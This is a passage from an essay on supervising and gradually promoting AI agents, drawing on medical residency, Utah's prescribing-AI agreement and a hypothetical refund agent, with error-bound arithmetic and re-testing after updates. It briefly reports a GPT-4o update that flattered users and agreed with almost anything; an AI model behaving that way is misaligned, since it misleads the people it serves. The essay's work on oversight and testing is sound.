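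Under the draft law, anyone who controls an AI system that acts before review could be sued for malpractice as a healthcare provider. If several parties control the system, a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. But the law would presume that a clinician who acted on a mistaken AI output had met the standard of care, unless a reasonable professional would have caught the error. This protects honest reviewers, but it may also make agreeing with the AI feel safer than overruling it.

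Jurors may add to that pressure. Nonalgorithmic describes an American experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. With no AI involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. That figure fell to 48.8% when participants were told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A physician who overrules an AI's warning therefore takes a legal risk, which might partly explain a high rate of agreement with its warnings, although Doctronic's physicians still overruled nearly a third of the warnings.

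Other states are writing their own rules. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July, according to figures Tanner cites. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, said "we don't know" whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis.

From December 28, federal rules will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs, which could make medical AI harder to judge. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy could make it easier to use, because Medicare would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function by itself.

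### Licences, benchmarks and permanent assistants

A licence could provide the missing stage above Utah's temporary agreements. In November 2025, Bressman and colleagues proposed in JAMA Internal Medicine that clinical AI should earn a licence by passing examinations and then working under supervision for a period. Combining the two is attractive because examinations can include rare cases that may never come up during the supervised period. Gray and colleagues found that doctors' examination scores predicted patients' deaths better than supervisors' ratings did. But the same score may not mean the same thing for a model that has never examined a patient.

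An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 likewise starts with benchmarks, followed by confirmation in clinical use and monitoring after release. This order makes good use of an AI's main advantage over a trainee, since developers can test it on thousands of invented patients before using it with a real one. Utah's agreement with Doctronic relies nearly entirely on results from real patients. A set of invented renewal requests for each of the 192 medicines, including several where the right answer is to stop the drug, would have covered cases that the first 250 patients probably won't.

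The American Medical Association has also adopted the language of entrustment. Its October 2026 framework holds that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*).

Staged release does not imply that every clinical AI should move towards independence. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels that apply to a particular task and action in a particular workflow.

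| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Provides information |
| A1 | Advises on a decision |
| A2 | Prepares an action that a person must authorise |
| A3 | Acts within set bounds without authorisation for each case |
| A4 | Manages care and adapts as it goes |

Liu and Liu emphasise two boundaries. Between A1 and A2, the AI begins to prepare orders that are ready to carry out, so a careless click can turn a suggestion into treatment. Between A2 and A3, it no longer needs anyone's approval for the individual patient. They want each system to have a written scope of practice, a safety case that links its authority to evidence from the place where it works, and a way to downgrade or suspend it when the supporting conditions fail. They regard the higher levels as optional, and a system may appropriately stay at A1 or A2 indefinitely. Their examples, which include documented systems and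 invented scenarios, show how to classify an AI but provide no evidence that any level is safe.

The "AI Resident" in a November 2026 article in PLOS Digital Health prepares work for a clinician to review and is not meant to gain more independence. The name is a little misleading, since hospitals train residents to eventually work without supervision. The arrangement is practical because nobody has to predict how the AI would behave alone. Its weakness is that the clinician must check the AI's work carefully for as long as it is in use.

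### Which parts of entrustment survive

Utah has copied the outward structure of clinical training quite closely. Doctronic's AI has a defined task, a list of exclusions, three levels of supervision and a duty to call for help. Its permission expires, and the agreement requires a log of every decision.

The judgement about when to move to the next level is much weaker than in clinical training. A clinical competency committee draws on evaluations from several people who have seen the resident in different settings, whereas the published results for Doctronic come from its own physicians. The agreement also provides for a language model to check every conversation, but this model is part of Doctronic's own monitoring system, so it isn't independent, and it might make the same mistakes as the prescribing AI.

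Nobody has taken on the role of the flight instructor who signs the logbook. Doctronic's agreement allows a physician who never deals with the patient to be the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorises. The state will not enforce certain rules against unlawful or unprofessional conduct if the physician relies on the AI only in this way. The patient keeps any right to sue, and Doctronic remains responsible for monitoring the system. The physician's name on the prescription still suggests that a particular doctor has judged the renewal, although by the third phase probably no doctor will have seen it.

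A sensible promotion scheme also needs a way to demote the AI. Either the state or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the state can require changes if it sees a risk. But the three phases run in only one direction. If physicians found a run of bad renewals in a monthly sample, no rule would automatically restore checks on every prescription, either for all medicines or just for one class. Officials would have to negotiate a change or shut down the whole service, and they may hesitate to shut it down once thousands of patients depend on it.

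## What promotion means for an agent that does not learn

A resident is usually a better doctor after treating 250 patients under supervision, but a prescribing AI is the same after 250 renewals as it was at the start, unless somebody has changed it. Supervision has only taught its supervisors more about it. So a company should decide how long to supervise a fixed agent, and what would justify stopping, differently than it would for a resident.

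### Cases that teach and test

Gawande and his supervisors both learned from his failed central lines. *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* describes ad hoc entrustment as both an occasion for feedback and a source of data for whoever later decides on standing permission. According to *An Innovative Undergraduate Medical Curriculum Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, students can't earn formal entrustment until they have had experience with increasing responsibility.

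Educators generally think a trainee learns most from work that is slightly too hard. Ochoa-Parra, Holguín-Carvajal and Martínez-Borrero (2024), in *Toma de decisiones de encomienda y evaluación de las actividades profesionales confiables*, reviewed 33 studies of entrustment. They call the gap between what a trainee has mastered and the next level the zone of proximal development. They want supervisors to entrust tasks in that gap even though the trainee may do them badly at first, and they accept some initial risk to patients for the sake of the trainee's growth.

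In *How supervisor trust affects early residents' learning and patient care*, residents complained that supervisors who trusted them too little held back their learning by giving them only simple tasks or no part in decisions. They also described being trusted too much, when a task was beyond them. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* reports that micromanaged trainees end up poorly prepared for independent practice.

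Most of this evidence comes from what people told researchers. Nineteen of the 33 studies were qualitative and only one was an experiment. *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses* says that the effects of entrustment schemes on learning are only beginning to be understood. Trainees improve with practice, but there is less evidence that giving them responsibility in carefully chosen steps makes them improve faster.

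A trainee's improvement can be large. *Defining competency in flexible cystoscopy* (MacKenzie and Aning, 2016) follows one junior doctor who was learning to examine the bladder with a thin camera, always supervised by a more senior doctor. Over 383 procedures, the trainee's failure rate was 38% in the first third, 13% in the second and 6% in the last. The average for the whole period is about 19%, three times the final rate, so anyone deciding what this trainee may do next should mostly ignore the first hundred cases.

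### What is left when the teaching goes

If the mix of cases stays the same, a fixed agent is as likely to be wrong in its last supervised case as in its first. Its answers to the same request may vary from day to day, but it doesn't improve with practice.

The shop should therefore give early failures as much weight as recent ones. Suppose the refund agent makes eight mistakes in its first hundred drafts, five in the second hundred and two in the third. The decline could be chance, because an agent that is always wrong in 5% of cases will make fewer mistakes in each successive batch about one time in nine. The best estimate of the agent's error rate is still 15 mistakes in 300, or 5%, and the shop would probably underestimate it by promoting the agent on the last hundred drafts alone.

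Statisticians who study trainees limit the weight of early failures because trainees learn. *Learning curve for microscopic unilateral laminectomy for bilateral decompression surgery* describes a test that assumes the surgeon is not yet proficient at the start and keeps a running score that cannot fall below zero, so early failures don't accumulate. *HipSim*, a simulator for hip fracture surgery, uses a version in which a success adds one point, a failure subtracts seven, and 13 points complete a level. A trainee who fails the first five operations can therefore pass by succeeding in the next 13. If a fixed agent had that record, somebody should find out whether the agent, the cases or the reviewer had changed.

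An agent that does not learn will not improve with practice. If it misjudges stained coats now, it will still misjudge them after handling another thousand. Time in service therefore matters only because it brings in rare cases, and stored requests can replace some of the waiting. A shop that has kept its return requests from the last two Christmases can use them to test how the agent handles unwanted presents, without waiting for the next Christmas.

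Promoting an agent early is also harder to justify. A hospital can defend letting a resident try something difficult because the resident learns from mistakes, which benefits future patients. A fixed agent's mistakes produce only information, which the shop could have got with less harm by reading drafts.

However, the shop can do much of the testing at once, which is a large advantage. At 200 requests a day, it takes 15 days to see 3,000 live requests, while the agent could work through 3,000 stored ones in an afternoon. The slow part is establishing the right answers, which would take an employee 75 hours at 90 seconds per request. Tests on stored requests also leave out how people would respond to the agent. If the agent asks for a second photograph, no customer will send one, and a fraudster whose first story failed can't try another. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from live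 conversations, real or staged.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose employees check n of the agent's decisions and find no mistakes. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Mistakes this would allow at 200 requests a day |
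|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 6 a day |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2 or 3 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 50 days |

Drug safety specialists use a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and warns that the drug may still cause them. The full formula also works for other confidence levels, an advantage that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out for a similar expression. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 raises the confidence level to 99%, and 250 clean cases then give a bound of 1.8%.

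A few good weeks are weak evidence for promoting an agent. Even if it makes no mistakes in the first stage, its error rate could be as high as 3.0% after Nolla's 100 patients or 1.2% after Doctronic's 250. A single mistake in 250 cases raises that upper bound to 1.9%.

The bound applies to the mixture of cases as a whole. If only 60 of the 3,000 clean cases were stained coats, the agent could still be wrong on up to 4.9% of stained coats. The shop should calculate a separate bound for each class of case it cares about, and will often find it has very little evidence for the ones that worry it most.

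The calculation assumes that the cases are independent draws from the mix the agent will face after promotion. The cases aren't independent if, for example, one faulty batch of kettles brings in 60 almost identical claims. Getting them all right is little better evidence than getting one right, and the same is true of running one request 60 times. A misread policy clause doesn't break the assumption, because a random sample will include that clause about as often as real work does. The assumption also fails if the mix changes, which can happen for the same reasons that a sign-off needs an expiry date.

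It also assumes that the reviewers notice mistakes. If they catch only four out of five, the bound after 250 apparently clean cases is about 1.5% instead of 1.2%. The shop can find out how many they catch by slipping in drafts with deliberate errors.

### Knowing when to stop

A company that fixes the number of test cases in advance will often check more than it needs to. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that lets people stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To use it, the company first picks one error rate that is good enough and another that is too high. At 200 requests a day, it might choose 0.5%, or one mistake a day, as good enough and 2%, or four a day, as too high. It also accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good agent and a 5% risk of promoting a bad one.

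The shop then tracks how many times more likely the record would be from an agent with a 2% error rate than from one with a 0.5% error rate. This ratio starts at 1. A correct decision is slightly less likely from the worse agent, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985. A mistake is four times as likely from the worse agent, so it multiplies the ratio by 4. The shop promotes the agent if the ratio falls to 1/19 (0.05 divided by 0.95) and rejects it if the ratio reaches 19.

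If every case is clean, the ratio reaches 1/19 after 194 cases. Each mistake multiplies the ratio by 4, which takes about 91 more clean cases to cancel. If the agent makes a third mistake within the first 82 cases, or a fourth within the first 175, the shop can stop early and reject it.

An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 38% chance of handling its first 194 cases without a mistake, compared with 2% for an agent with a 2% error rate. The more accurate agent will need a little over 300 cases on average. An agent with an error rate of about 1% could pass or fail, which is tolerable if the shop chose its two rates honestly.

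Medical researchers have used the same formulas. *Achieving Lumbar Epidural Block Competency in Inexperienced Trainees* set the acceptable failure rate at 10%, the unacceptable rate at 30% and both error risks at 10%. With those settings, nine successful procedures in a row are enough to meet the standard. Success meant finishing without the tutor's help, so many failures would have ended with the tutor stepping in. The standard can therefore be much looser than the refund agent's, since nobody will be standing by to step in when the agent fails after promotion.

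Wald's test assumes that the error rate never changes. That is doubtful for a trainee but true of a fixed agent as long as the mix of cases stays the same, so the test suits refund agents rather well, though it suits doctors only roughly.

The test counts all mistakes equally, but a missed injury claim matters far more than a £5 overpayment. For serious mistakes, the shop could run a second test that distinguishes an error rate of 0.05% from one of 0.2%, both ten times stricter than in the first test. The agent would need 1,961 clean cases to pass. For mistakes the shop wants to keep below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean cases, or 150 days of requests. At around that point, it makes more sense to take the dangerous cases away from the agent than to keep testing it.

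### A promotion rule written for a learner

*The Digital Apprentice*, by Travis Weber and Rohit Taneja of the company Pheo, proposes a promotion rule for an agent that learns from corrections. The system saves each correction and retrieves it when a similar request comes in. If enough corrections accumulate, the company can use them to retrain the model. The rule suits this kind of agent but causes problems if a company applies it to one that does not learn.

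The system divides an agent's outputs at one skill into successive windows and calculates the share in each window that needed a correction. To be promoted, the agent must meet these conditions:

1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The correction rate is no higher than a set limit.
3. If the company has a validated automatic scorer, enough of the outputs reach an acceptable score.
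4. A person authorises the promotion.

A fixed agent can meet the first condition only by chance. *The Digital Apprentice* does not specify the window size. Assuming windows of 100 outputs and reviewers who correct every mistake, the chances of meeting it at any one check are as follows.

| True error rate of a fixed agent | Chance of showing "improvement" |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43% |
| 1% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
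| 0% | 0% |

A promotion condition that requires improvement is harder for a better agent to meet, and a flawless agent can never meet it. An agent meets it most easily if it did badly three windows ago. The other conditions would still block a poor agent, so the likely result is an arbitrary delay for a good one. Even an agent that learns would struggle to meet the condition once it had little left to learn.

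A steady fall in a fixed agent's correction rate should worry the shop, because the agent hasn't improved. Either the requests have become easier or the reviewers have stopped reading carefully. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate can mean complacent reviewers as well as a competent agent, and they recommend monitoring the reviewers and occasionally planting test cases. But their first condition counts a falling rate in the agent's favour, even if the rate is falling because a reviewer is gradually losing interest.

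For a fixed agent, a company could drop that condition and apply the second to every output it has checked from the current version, using the upper bound instead of the raw rate. The rest of the design is worth keeping, especially the automatic demotion when corrections exceed a set rate or requests become too unfamiliar. After a demotion, the agent must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

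There is little evidence so far about the promotion rule. In a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, one AI model wrote professional advice and another scored it on six qualities. The average score was 0.717 with simple document retrieval and 0.957 after the system had organised the professional's methods and style into reference material. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the score fell to 0.930, and a change of technique brought it back to 0.957. The output was scored before any person had checked it. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests, and say they meant to illustrate the mechanisms, not to establish a general result.

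### Why keep the steps at all

If the agent doesn't learn, one might conclude that the shop should test it thoroughly on stored requests and then either release it fully or reject it. On this view, gradual promotion makes sense for people because they need the practice, but it would serve no purpose for the agent.

I expect that to be right for some tasks, such as sorting requests by product, where mistakes do little harm and stored cases resemble live ones. For refunds, it leaves out what the shop doesn't know on the first day. Suppose the agent gets 5% of live requests wrong because of a fault that the stored cases didn't reveal. If the shop lets the agent act alone at once, it will make about 70 wrong decisions in the first week. If employees approve its first 194 drafts instead, they should see nine or ten mistakes before any customer is affected, and the chance that they see none is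 about one in 20,000. The supervised stage is worth having whether or not the agent learns from it, because it limits the harm while the shop is most uncertain.

The steps also test the systems around the agent. The payment system may send a refund twice when it times out. The screen for cancelling payments may hide the customer's earlier claims. Neither fault shows up while the agent is writing its decisions to a file that nobody acts on, and the shop would rather find both at ten refunds a day than at 200.

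The supervised period still trains the employees, even though the agent does not learn. After a few weeks of correcting its drafts, they know that it handles invoices well but accepts photographs too readily, and they can direct their later spot checks accordingly. They also learn how to stop the agent, which they may need to do quickly.

Some schemes for clinical AI already justify their levels without mentioning learning. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels, in which a system first raises alerts, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally takes a limited direct part in the work. The system moves up when evidence of its reliability has accumulated. Human supervisors correct systemic errors and work out where the AI's authority should end. The shop keeps its steps for similar reasons.

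Each promotion should depend on the error rates that the checked cases rule out, not on a fixed schedule. An agent that passes Wald's test on store credit on Tuesday need not wait until the end of the quarter for promotion on that task.

### Agents that keep notes

Many agents now store lessons from past cases, so not every agent is fixed. If this works well, the shop's agent becomes more like a resident again, and its early failures start to become less useful for predicting how it will perform.

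*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this in simulated customer service for a bank. Its authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system used in the study. The agent had to find the rules in about 700 policy documents and deal with a customer played by another model. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times. After each attempt, one version of the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, while another also received the correct sequence of actions if it had failed.

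| Agent | No memory | Told only right or wrong | Given the correct actions after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The figures are average success rates over the four rounds. Without memory, success stayed flat from round to round, as expected for a fixed agent. With memory and corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth, so it improved with experience even though its parameters never changed.

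The learning was narrower than a resident's, however. A resident who has struggled with three difficult patients is usually somewhat better prepared for a fourth with a different problem. The agent's gains came from repeating the same tasks. When it first attempted the later tasks, its memory held lessons from most of the earlier ones, but it did no better than the agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule.

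The agents also lost some of their gains. When Mistral Large solved a task after receiving corrections, it failed the same task in the next round 35% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 17% of the time, compared with 30% without memory. Each condition ran only once. The feedback in the study was always correct, but a shop's feedback would be less reliable. For example, an employee who refunds a regular customer for a stained coat out of kindness may teach the agent that all stained coats deserve a refund.

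*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 17 combinations of model and software on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The agents kept their memories throughout. The best, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. Feedback and a second attempt raised the share of levels cleared by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from the second attempt alone, and the researchers note that measuring the contribution of memory would require a comparison with agents whose memory is reset before each task.

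The software around the model mattered more than the feedback did. The same six models averaged 28.2% in one program and 16.8% in another. How well an agent learns evidently depends on the whole agent version, so a shop can't tell from the model's name alone.

The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) reports that agents get worse when their memory grows without limit, because stored errors spread. According to *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a rule an agent learned from one family of tasks can leak into others through shared memory. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) found that one memory design gave fairly steady gains over long sequences of tasks, while others were more prone to decay. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long deployments and keep repeating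 the same errors.

So memory restores part of the analogy, but not the argument for giving the agent work slightly beyond its ability. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. When it was told only whether it had succeeded, it solved five of them. Most of the benefit came from being given the answer, and an agent can be given the answer just as well when its mistake was in an unsent draft. People seem to need some real responsibility to grow, but the refund agent can learn the same lesson about a coat whether or not the shop has paid the refund.

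Promotion may even slow the agent's learning. While the agent is drafting, employees correct every mistake they notice. Once it acts alone, they see only a sample of its work, and complaints are a poor substitute for reviewing the rest. A shop that wants its agent to keep learning has to keep paying somebody to correct it.

Learning also makes the agent harder to test, since each stored lesson creates a new version. The shop could compromise by collecting lessons for a month, adding them all at once and running the stored requests again. If it then left the memory alone until the next update, the agent would stay fixed and the arithmetic would apply.

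### Practice before the first patient

Developers can also train an agent before anyone uses it. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind and Google Research, trained a Gemini model on about 57,000 simulated patients, using a method they named after medical residency. Another model played each patient, and a third graded the consultation on matters such as the diagnosis, the treatment plan and how the agent spoke to the patient. The training then changed the agent's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely, whereas an agent that keeps notes leaves its parameters unchanged.

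The simulated patients could be difficult. One of them, Wendi, has swollen lips and says she takes a blood pressure pill, but gives its name only if the doctor asks. The pill is lisinopril, which can cause dangerous swelling. In the published example, the agent asks for the name and sends her to emergency care.

In tests with patients designed to mislead it, the trained agent missed warning signs in 31.5% of cases, down from 45.5% before training. It failed to ask a critical question in 43.5%, down from 65.5%. It underestimated urgency about as often as before. Clinicians who compared the two versions without knowing which was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases.

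The clinicians' verdict is stronger evidence than the failure rates, which came from the same automatic grader that had guided the training. Liévin and colleagues found that this grader favoured the trained agent. On two outside benchmarks, most results moved in the right direction, but the improvements were not statistically significant. Nobody has yet tried the trained agent with real patients, and it still misses warning signs in nearly a third of hard cases.

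Despite the name, this is closer to a flight simulator than to a residency. The agent conducted whole consultations from the beginning, and its authority did not widen as it improved. Gradual promotion was unnecessary because its mistakes hurt no one. A developer can let an agent fail with a thousand simulated patients, whereas a hospital has to limit residents to cases they can safely attempt.

The developer releases a fixed agent when training stops. Practice may have made the agent much better, as it does a resident, but the failures during training came from earlier versions and are weak evidence about the released one. A hospital that adopts the agent would have to start counting clean cases from zero, with its own patients.

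## Uneven ability, updates, copies and less able supervisors

Hospitals assume four things about residents that a company can't assume about an AI agent. A resident who can manage a complicated birth can also manage a simple one. A resident who gets permission on Monday is still the same person on Tuesday. A mistaken permission gives only one resident too much independence. And the attending usually knows more than the resident does.

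### Good at hard cases, unreliable on easy ones

As trainees improve, supervisors normally stop checking their simple cases before their harder ones. The refund shop does the same by sending injury claims and orders above £50 to an employee and letting the agent settle the rest.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can do elementary tasks every time. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 prompts that most people can answer. In one, the model counts the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it names the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes as one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or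 layout.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and all variations of a prompt, the same five averaged 85.8% of prompt families, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Weaker models' scores fell far more. Among 12 models that Kelly and colleagues highlight, the least consistent passed only 18.6% of families, although all 12 could solve nearly all the families on some attempt.

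Much of the drop comes from the strict standard. With four attempts at each of four prompts, a model needs 16 correct answers to pass a family. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would pass only about 61% of families. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster in a few families, and they must answer the others almost perfectly. That is fairly good news for a company, which can find such clusters by testing, but only if someone thinks to check whether a model that can do graduate mathematics can also count mugs.

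Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts and the failure looked absurd, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Within the exam, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

Counting seems to be especially hard for AI models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) covers 21 visual abilities, and counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as models improved overall. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting tangled loops. The best of six models solved 10.6% of its problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding tests, solved 3.5%. Companies have released stronger models since that study in July.

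The refund shop's agent may handle a forty-message dispute about a sofa well, then refund three mugs when a customer sends a photograph of a set of six and says that two arrived broken. An employee choosing which cases to check would probably read the sofa dispute and skip the mugs. The shop should therefore include many routine requests in its stored test, run each several times with slightly different photographs, and choose cases for later review at random.

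The US Chamber of Commerce argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that tests of medical AI should establish where a system performs reliably on defined tasks, and should avoid broad claims of "competency". The Chamber represents companies that would have to pass the tests, but I think it is right here. Entrustable professional activities serve the same purpose for people, but an agent's work needs to be divided more finely, because its ability can vary sharply within what a person would consider one task.

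### A different agent overnight

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said its tests before release had generally looked good, but none had checked for this kind of flattery. A shop's refund agent built on that model could have become more generous overnight, even if the shop had not changed its instructions.

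An update can also make an agent better on average but worse at something the shop needs. In *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but did worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. The models come from different companies, but a shop that replaced Qwen with Astra would experience the change as an update. Its agent would probably see better in most respects but might be worse at judging stained coats.

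Overall error rates can hide this. Suppose the old version gets 20 of the shop's 400 stored requests wrong, and the new one gets 12 wrong. The new version might have fixed 8 mistakes and made no new ones, or fixed 18 and made 10 new ones, all in requests about stained coats. The shop can tell which happened only by comparing the two versions request by request.

The FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, raises the problem and describes some options without setting policy. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the tests a product passed before release could serve as a baseline. The maker could repeat them after a change to the model, its prompts, its safety filters or the way it looks up information, and compare the results.

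The FDA has not decided how closely to oversee such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes approaches ranging from having the maker document a change in its own quality records to requiring FDA authorisation before the change is made. A maker could also get some changes approved in advance by describing them in a plan, but Hall Render points out that changes to generative AI may be hard to describe beforehand.

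Many device makers rent their model from another company, which may update it on its own schedule. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA holds the device maker responsible for the finished product and asks how makers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including a commitment to announce updates, but acknowledges that they may have little reason to do so.

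In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), regulatory consultant Adrienne Lenz notes that existing rules require fresh verification after a design change, but generative AI may drift without any single change to trigger it. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the engineering consultancy Innolitics, describes one answer that the firm first proposed in 2024. The device maker would repeat a fixed test every night to detect whether a supplier had changed the model without notice.

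The refund shop could do this cheaply with 100 stored requests that its agent has always decided correctly. If an update made the agent decide 2% of such requests wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake on the first night would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The shop could also ask its supplier to keep the model fixed until an agreed date. Innolitics recommends negotiating both a fixed version and notice of changes.

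Even a well-run system can sometimes use a second model. The AI examiner in *Explain Your Code* (2026), which questioned university students about their programming exercises, used its fallback model in only 3 of 2,192 calls. Those three calls still came from a different version of the agent, so a company with a fallback model needs to test that version too.

### How much to re-test

Any change to the agent should suspend its permission until someone with authority signs off again, but the evidence required can vary. The shop can keep using the old version while it tests the new one, unless the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

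| Change to the refund agent | Can the promotion carry over? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A different or retrained model | No | All the stored requests, then a new supervised run |
| A new tool, or wider powers for an old one | Not for tasks that use the tool | Stored requests with the tool failing, then supervised cases |
| A new refund rule | Not for cases the rule affects | New answers for those stored requests, then supervised cases |
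| A batch of lessons added to memory | Yes, after a clean re-test | All the stored requests, compared with the old version |
| New wording meant to leave decisions alone | Yes, after a clean re-test | All the stored requests, compared with the old version |
| A lower cap or a tool removed | Yes, after a short check | Requests the agent must now hand over |

The table is based on how much of the agent's behaviour a change could affect. A new model could change any of it, while a new sentence about tone should change very little. Nobody can be sure of that just by reading the sentence, so the shop should still run every stored request. The re-test is short because employees only need to review the requests on which the two versions reach different decisions, which would be ten if they agreed on 390 of 400.

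A new version can pass a re-test and still have rare faults. If it makes no new mistakes in 400 requests, the 95% upper bound on its rate of new mistakes is about 0.75%, which would allow one or two a day at the shop's usual 200 requests. A signer might accept that risk after a change of wording but not after a change of model.

After a change of model, the shop can save much of the work of a new supervised run by having the new version decide live requests alongside the old one, without its decisions taking effect. It would decide 3,000 requests in 15 days. If the two versions differed on 2% of them, an employee would examine those 60 decisions in an hour and a half, instead of spending 75 hours on all 3,000. The FDA's paper calls this kind of silent trial in medicine "shadow deployment".

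The comparison finds only differences between the two versions, so it misses any mistake that both make. Some differences will also be due to chance, since the same version can answer the same request in two ways. The shop can measure this chance variation by running the old version twice on the same requests. A silent trial, like a stored test, also doesn't show how customers would respond. After the silent trial, the new version should therefore handle a few hundred cases under supervision before it acts alone.

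### One decision, many copies

The shop may run twenty copies of its agent on a busy afternoon, all under the same sign-off. If one copy misreads a clause in the refund policy, the others probably do too.

Suppose a clause affects 200 refunds a month and anyone reading it has a 5% chance of misunderstanding it. If twenty employees handle ten of these refunds each, the shop should expect an average of ten wrong refunds a month. If one agent handles all 200, the average is the same, but the risk of a large loss is much higher because there is a 5% chance that all 200 refunds will be wrong.

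| Outcome in a month | Twenty employees | One agent, many copies |
|---|---|---|
| No refunds wrong | 36% | 95% |
| 50 or more refunds wrong | About 0.3% | 5% |
| All 200 wrong | Practically never | 5% |

This assumes that the employees' mistakes are independent, which they won't be if the same manager trained them all. But two employees who read the clause differently may also discover the difference over lunch. Twenty copies of one agent will probably read it the same way, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

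AI models can answer more consistently than people when the wording of a question changes. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared answers to differently worded versions of the same questions about values. People answered consistently about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models always did. Agents are evidently less consistent about pictures, as *Humanity's First Exam* found, so the shop should expect misreadings of clauses to recur more regularly than miscounts of mugs.

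*Explain Your Code* describes an AI examiner that repeatedly made the same error. It examined 247 students in 546 sittings, with no staff in the room and nobody reviewing a grade before the system recorded it. Students could appeal to a teaching assistant, who read the transcript and the code. Of the 23 appeals, 13 came from that one error, which staff then corrected for every affected student.

Human examiners might have made as many mistakes, but probably not the same one 13 times. However, correcting one human examiner's habit seldom fixes the grades other examiners have given. The course also depended heavily on appeals to find errors. An error that raised students' grades would have been much harder to find, just as the shop rarely hears from customers it has overpaid.

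A second model can check the first, but it may have the same weaknesses. If two models are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.25% of cases. If they share half their errors, both will be wrong in 2.5% of cases, ten times as often.

The evidence suggests that models from different companies share many failures. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to *HumanSightBench*, all eight models tested failed the same 16% of its 2,876 items in all three runs. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgements with people's in published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments. It concludes that switching to another family of models is unlikely by itself to close the gap with people.

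*An Exam for Active Observers* provides some evidence to the contrary, since the problems that different models solved overlapped only weakly. But even the best model failed about 90% of the problems, so the models still shared most of their failures. A second model from another company would catch some of the refund agent's mistakes, but the shop should measure how many by giving both models the same stored requests.

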